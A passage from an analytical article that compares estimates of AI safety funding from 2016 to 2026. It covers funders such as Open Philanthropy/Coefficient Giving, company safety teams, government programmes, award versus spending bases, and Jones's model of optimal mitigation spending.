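Some of the FTX Future Fund's awards may never have been spent. The fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency company FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimated that it gave $32 million to AI safety between February and August, including $5 million to Ought for a research tool called Elicit and $250,000 to AI Impacts for a survey. He left out grants made after 1 August because recipients had to return many of them in the bankruptcy. He warned that $32 million could still be too high if the fund had not paid all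 the earlier grants. The 2026 compilation lists only $18.7 million in named grants.

### Company teams and universities

Like Farquhar, McAleese had to estimate company spending from staff numbers. He multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

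| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

McAleese's total for the four companies was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the low and high ends in the table gives a much wider range, about $12 million to $73 million. His model probably treated the four estimates as independent, so errors for different companies would partly cancel. But he could easily have made the same mistake for all four, such as in deciding which employees count as safety staff, in which case the wider range would be more realistic.

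The total is about 15 times the $2.10 million that Farquhar forecast for industry in 2017. Most of the increase comes from additional staff. The midpoints of McAleese's ranges add up to 60 people, compared with seven full-time equivalents in Farquhar's forecast. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 each, they would have cost $18 million, so the remaining $14 million of the total comes from higher costs per person.

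For universities, McAleese's best guess was $1 million a year, with a range of $0.22 million to $64 million. He counted only work that the main effective altruism funders had not already paid for. The low end covers only academics connected to effective altruism, and the high end adds contributions from other academics. That difference is the main reason the top is about 290 times the bottom, and better budget data would not settle whose work to count. His best guess is close to the low end because he thought funders such as Open Philanthropy already paid for most of the academic groups he had in mind.

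He also added $10 million for 2023 from a US National Science Foundation programme on safe AI systems. The programme was to spend $20 million over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Unless he subtracted that $5 million elsewhere, about $2.5 million a year appears in both funders' figures.

These other sources came to $45 million for 2023, including $1 million from smaller donors and $1 million from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least 10% of their income to charity. Adding the $80 million in grants gives roughly $125 million, or a few million less without the overlaps. Using the high end of the academic range instead of the best guess would raise that total by half.

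## How to compare figures for 2024 to 2026 with those of 2017

At least four figures exist for what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024, and the highest is six times the lowest. The 2026 compilation of events in the field's history reports about $28 million, for technical safety only. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, reports $46 million for the same category. Stephen McAleese found $63.6 million of AI safety grants in the public database. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports the highest figure, $168 million, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start).

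Most of the gap comes from a difference in scope. If Coefficient Giving meant the same thing by "technical safety" in both documents, $122 million of the $168 million went to security and fieldbuilding. Farquhar would probably have counted much of that, since his table had rows for outreach and training.

Unpublished grants may explain some of the rest. McAleese and the compiler could count only the grants Open Philanthropy had published, and McAleese counted in January 2025, so he would have missed any 2024 grants published later. But a later count should include more money, and the compiler, working in 2026, found $18 million less for technical safety than the funder reported. The compiler warned that the 2024 figure came from a different method than those for earlier years, and that Open Philanthropy had put the year at about $50 million. It is also unclear whether the $168 million includes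 grants for AI policy. A list of the grants behind it would settle both questions.

### McAleese's total for 2024

McAleese's $63.6 million was part of a total of $111.2 million for the whole field. The table compares that amount with his 2023 figures, in millions of dollars, and leaves out the company teams and universities that he included for 2023 but not for 2024.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
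| Open Philanthropy | 46.0 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30.0 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | – | 5.0 |
| AI Safety Fund (financed by AI companies) | – | 3.0 |
| Manifund (an open grant platform) | – | 1.5 |
| Other donors | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | 92.3 | 111.2 |

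The total rose by 20%, but Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave almost the same amount in both years, $80.3 million and then $80.8 million. The growth comes from funders that McAleese had not counted for 2023. OpenAI's grants and the AI Safety Fund were new, since both programmes began late that year. The Future of Life Institute and Manifund were already making grants in 2023, so part of the rise comes only from adding existing funders to the count.

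### Growth since 2024

Coefficient Giving's own series is the best guide to recent growth, because one organisation has described all three years in the same terms.

| $ millions committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Technical safety alone | 46 | 157 | no figure yet |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That may include its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. Five months earlier, the chief executive had warned in a letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

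The phrase "over $1 billion" can be misread, because Coefficient Giving also directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all the causes it supports, including global health and farm animal welfare.

A digest of AI safety funders, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, covers more donors. Many of its figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025, $ millions | Expected in 2026, $ millions |
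|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | – |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| **Sum** | 554 | 1,780 |

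Some of this money may be counted twice. The digest gives the example of the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes grants through Manifund. Adding more funders to the list would make the problem worse. For instance, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has its own grant programme, but FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says the money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant.

The digest's figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million, is higher than the funder's own figure of $351 million, even though the digest counts only public grants. The digest's figure covers two of Coefficient Giving's funds in full. One of them supports work on global catastrophic risks in general, so the $400 million probably includes some policy grants and some grants unrelated to AI.

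Much of the apparent fivefold rise from McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024 to the digest's $554 million for 2025 comes from the change of method. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure in both years gives about $216 million for 2024 and $505 million for 2025, or 2.3 times as much. Even that increase is probably a little high, because McAleese's list for 2024 doesn't include Longview or Macroscopic.

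Forecasts beyond 2026 are much less certain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed, as Chen (2026) noted in late November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also asked how much a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt AI safety funding, since several major donors' fortunes probably depend on that value. A count should include the projected money only once someone has at least committed it.

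### From commitments to spending

Coefficient Giving's totals are commitments, so they are on an award basis, unlike Farquhar's. Two of its 2026 grants show how much the choice of basis can change the figures. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The table is based on the assumptions that both grants start on 1 September 2026, that Redwood gets exactly $70 million, and that both organisations spend their grants evenly over time.

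| $ millions | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 15.1 |
| Redwood Research | 11.7 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| **Spending basis** | 19.2 | 57.7 | 46.0 | 15.1 |
| **Award basis** | 138.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 14% of the money would count towards 2026 on Farquhar's basis. The real share could be lower, because Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and can't spend at the full rate until it has hired people. The delay could be longer for Resolution, which is new.

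News reports can mix the two bases. Stan described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, which is about half of "more than $70 million" and may be one year's share of it. The article doesn't explain the difference.

Changes in grant length also distort measured growth. Coefficient Giving described the Epoch grant as more than double its support over the previous four years. The new grant lasts three years, so support per year rose by a factor of at least 2.7.

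A crude conversion for the whole portfolio is to assume that organisations spend half of each commitment in the year of the award and half in the next. Coefficient Giving's money would then have paid for about $260 million of work in 2025 and would pay for about $675 million in 2026. Spending would still grow very fast, but the 2026 figure is a third lower than the $1 billion of commitments.

### Governments

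Farquhar's table had no row for governments. The 2026 compilation lists eight public programmes, worth about $339 million in total. The UK accounts for most of this money, with $159 million for the AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, and $74 million for a programme at its research agency ARIA. Canada follows with $36.5 million over five years.

The compiler keeps four kinds of money apart. Itemised grants come to $763.6 million since 2005. Donors' annual totals are a separate series, in which Open Philanthropy's giving comes to $304.5 million, compared with $176.8 million in its itemised grants. Venture capital for safety start-ups comes to $268.5 million, on which investors expect a return. The fourth kind consists of pledges, budgets and field-wide estimates, which overlap too much to add up. It includes the FTX Future Fund's launch pledge of about $160 million, far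 more than the fund ever paid out.

The compiler concluded from these data that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The claim is plausible for that year alone, if money is counted when it is awarded. The UK announced £100 million (about $125 million) for its taskforce, while the three main philanthropic funders in McAleese's figures gave about $80 million.

Coefficient Giving committed $519 million for 2024 and 2025, more than all eight government programmes combined, even though some of those programmes last four or five years. The compiler had a figure of only $28 million for Coefficient Giving's 2024 giving and no AI total for 2025, so philanthropy seemed to be shrinking when it was growing rapidly.

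Annual budgets lead to the same conclusion. AISI's running costs are about £50 million a year, according to the compilation. With one year's share of the Canadian and Australian programmes, the total for the three countries is roughly $75 million, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. It is debatable how much of this Farquhar would have counted, because AISI also works on nearer-term security problems such as cyberattacks.

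Some of the money counted as government funding comes from other sources, because the UK figure includes the whole of AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The last two are also in the digest of funders, so adding AISI's total to the digest's would count their contributions twice.

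### The companies' own teams

The largest gap in recent counts is spending on company safety teams. The digest of funders leaves it out, and the latest public estimate seems to be McAleese's figure of $32 million a year, from about 2023.

A September 2025 headcount posted on the Effective Altruism Forum allows a rough update. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 10 at Conjecture. At McAleese's costs per person, those 95 people would cost $48 million a year.

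That is probably far too low. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2025 letter that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, the 85 people at the three largest companies would cost $170 million. Computing could add much more, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it goes to safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, then disbanded the team in May 2024.

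### Counting people instead

The same headcount includes estimates of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The total therefore grew to 2.75 times its 2022 size in three years, and the technical part doubled.

Counting people instead of money avoids distortions from inflation, regranting and multi-year grants recorded in a single year. It also allows a direct comparison for the companies, since Farquhar assumed 5.3 FTEs in industry in 2016. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 FTEs in 2025, or 16 times as many.

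The headcount also has weaknesses. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. A staff member at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on relevant governance questions. Another reader pointed out that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics. That reader expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely for university research.

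### A checklist for comparing two estimates

The steps below run roughly from the problems that can change a result most to the one that changes it least.

1. Scope: find out what each estimate counts as AI safety, and compare only the part that both cover.
2. Basis: check whether each figure is for awards or for spending, and spread multi-year grants over their terms if the two differ.
3. Sources: compare the lists of funders or recipients, and drop any that one list omits, unless it didn't exist at the time.
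4. Regranting: count each dollar only once, at its final recipient.
5. Industry: include company teams in both figures or in neither, and check the assumed cost per person.
6. Inflation: convert both figures to the same year's dollars. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025.

### How many times larger is the field?

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, compares the $9 million that "donors gave" in 2017 with the more than $400 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The comparison implies 44-fold growth but fails most of the checks. The $9 million is Farquhar's forecast of spending, not a record of donations, and $2.1 million of it was for company teams. The 2025 figure is one funder's awards. Measured by awards, Open Philanthropy alone gave $43.2 million for technical safety in 2017, mostly through its OpenAI grant.

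Other pairs of figures give very different answers.

| Comparison | Start, $ millions | End, $ millions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's spending in 2016, one funder's expected awards in 2026 | 6.56 | 1,000 | 152-fold |
| One funder's technical awards, 2016 and 2025 | 6.56 | 157 | 24-fold |
| One funder's technical awards, 2017 and 2025 | 43.2 | 157 | 3.6-fold |
| Field's spending, 2016 and 2025 | 6.56 | about 410 | about 60-fold |

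The 152-fold figure is the easiest to produce and the least meaningful. The two comparisons of one funder's awards are much more consistent, but moving the starting point by one year reduces the calculated growth from 24-fold to 3.6-fold because of one grant.

The last row comes closest to continuing Farquhar's series. Its end figure is the sum of half the $216 million that philanthropists committed in 2024, half the $505 million they committed in 2025, and about $50 million for company teams. It leaves out governments and accepts recent funders' definitions of AI safety. After inflation, growth would be about 47-fold. Pricing company staff at $2 million each would raise that to about 60-fold. It is therefore fair to say that funding is tens of times larger than in 2016, but a more precise multiple would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

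### Jones's calculation, and "just over $100m"

A more ambitious comparison sets actual funding against what a country ought to spend. The economist Charles Jones worked out such a sum for the United States. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, built a model on this idea. Society gives up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction, and it should stop when another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point

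s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, giving no weight to future generations. According to his August 2025 slides, the optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The weak point is effectiveness, because Jones had no data on how much safety a dollar buys. He instead assumed that spending a full year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the avoidable risk.

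Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, compared this result with global AI safety spending of "just over $100m" in 2024 and concluded that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The upper figure is too low because the post equates 8% of GDP with $1.5 trillion, which is only about 5% of GDP. The correct sum is about $2.3 trillion, which would make the multiple 23,000.

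The bigger problem is that the $100 million and Jones's "mitigation" differ in scope. The $100 million is probably McAleese's $111.2 million, which consists mainly of research grants and leaves out company teams and government institutes. It is supposed to be a world total, but Coefficient Giving's own 2024 figure is larger. Jones's "mitigation" includes anything that lowers the risk. He compares it to the 4% of GDP that the US lost by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic. One option he suggests is slowing AI development, and most of the cost of that would not appear in a grant database.

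The multiple also goes out of date quickly. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. That is about 600 times the $505 million that philanthropists committed in 2025 and 170 times the $1.78 billion that the digest expects for 2026. Jones thought $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, was easy to justify, and that is still 56 times the 2026 figure. The gap is large enough to remain after every correction on the checklist, provided that extra spending would reduce the risk.
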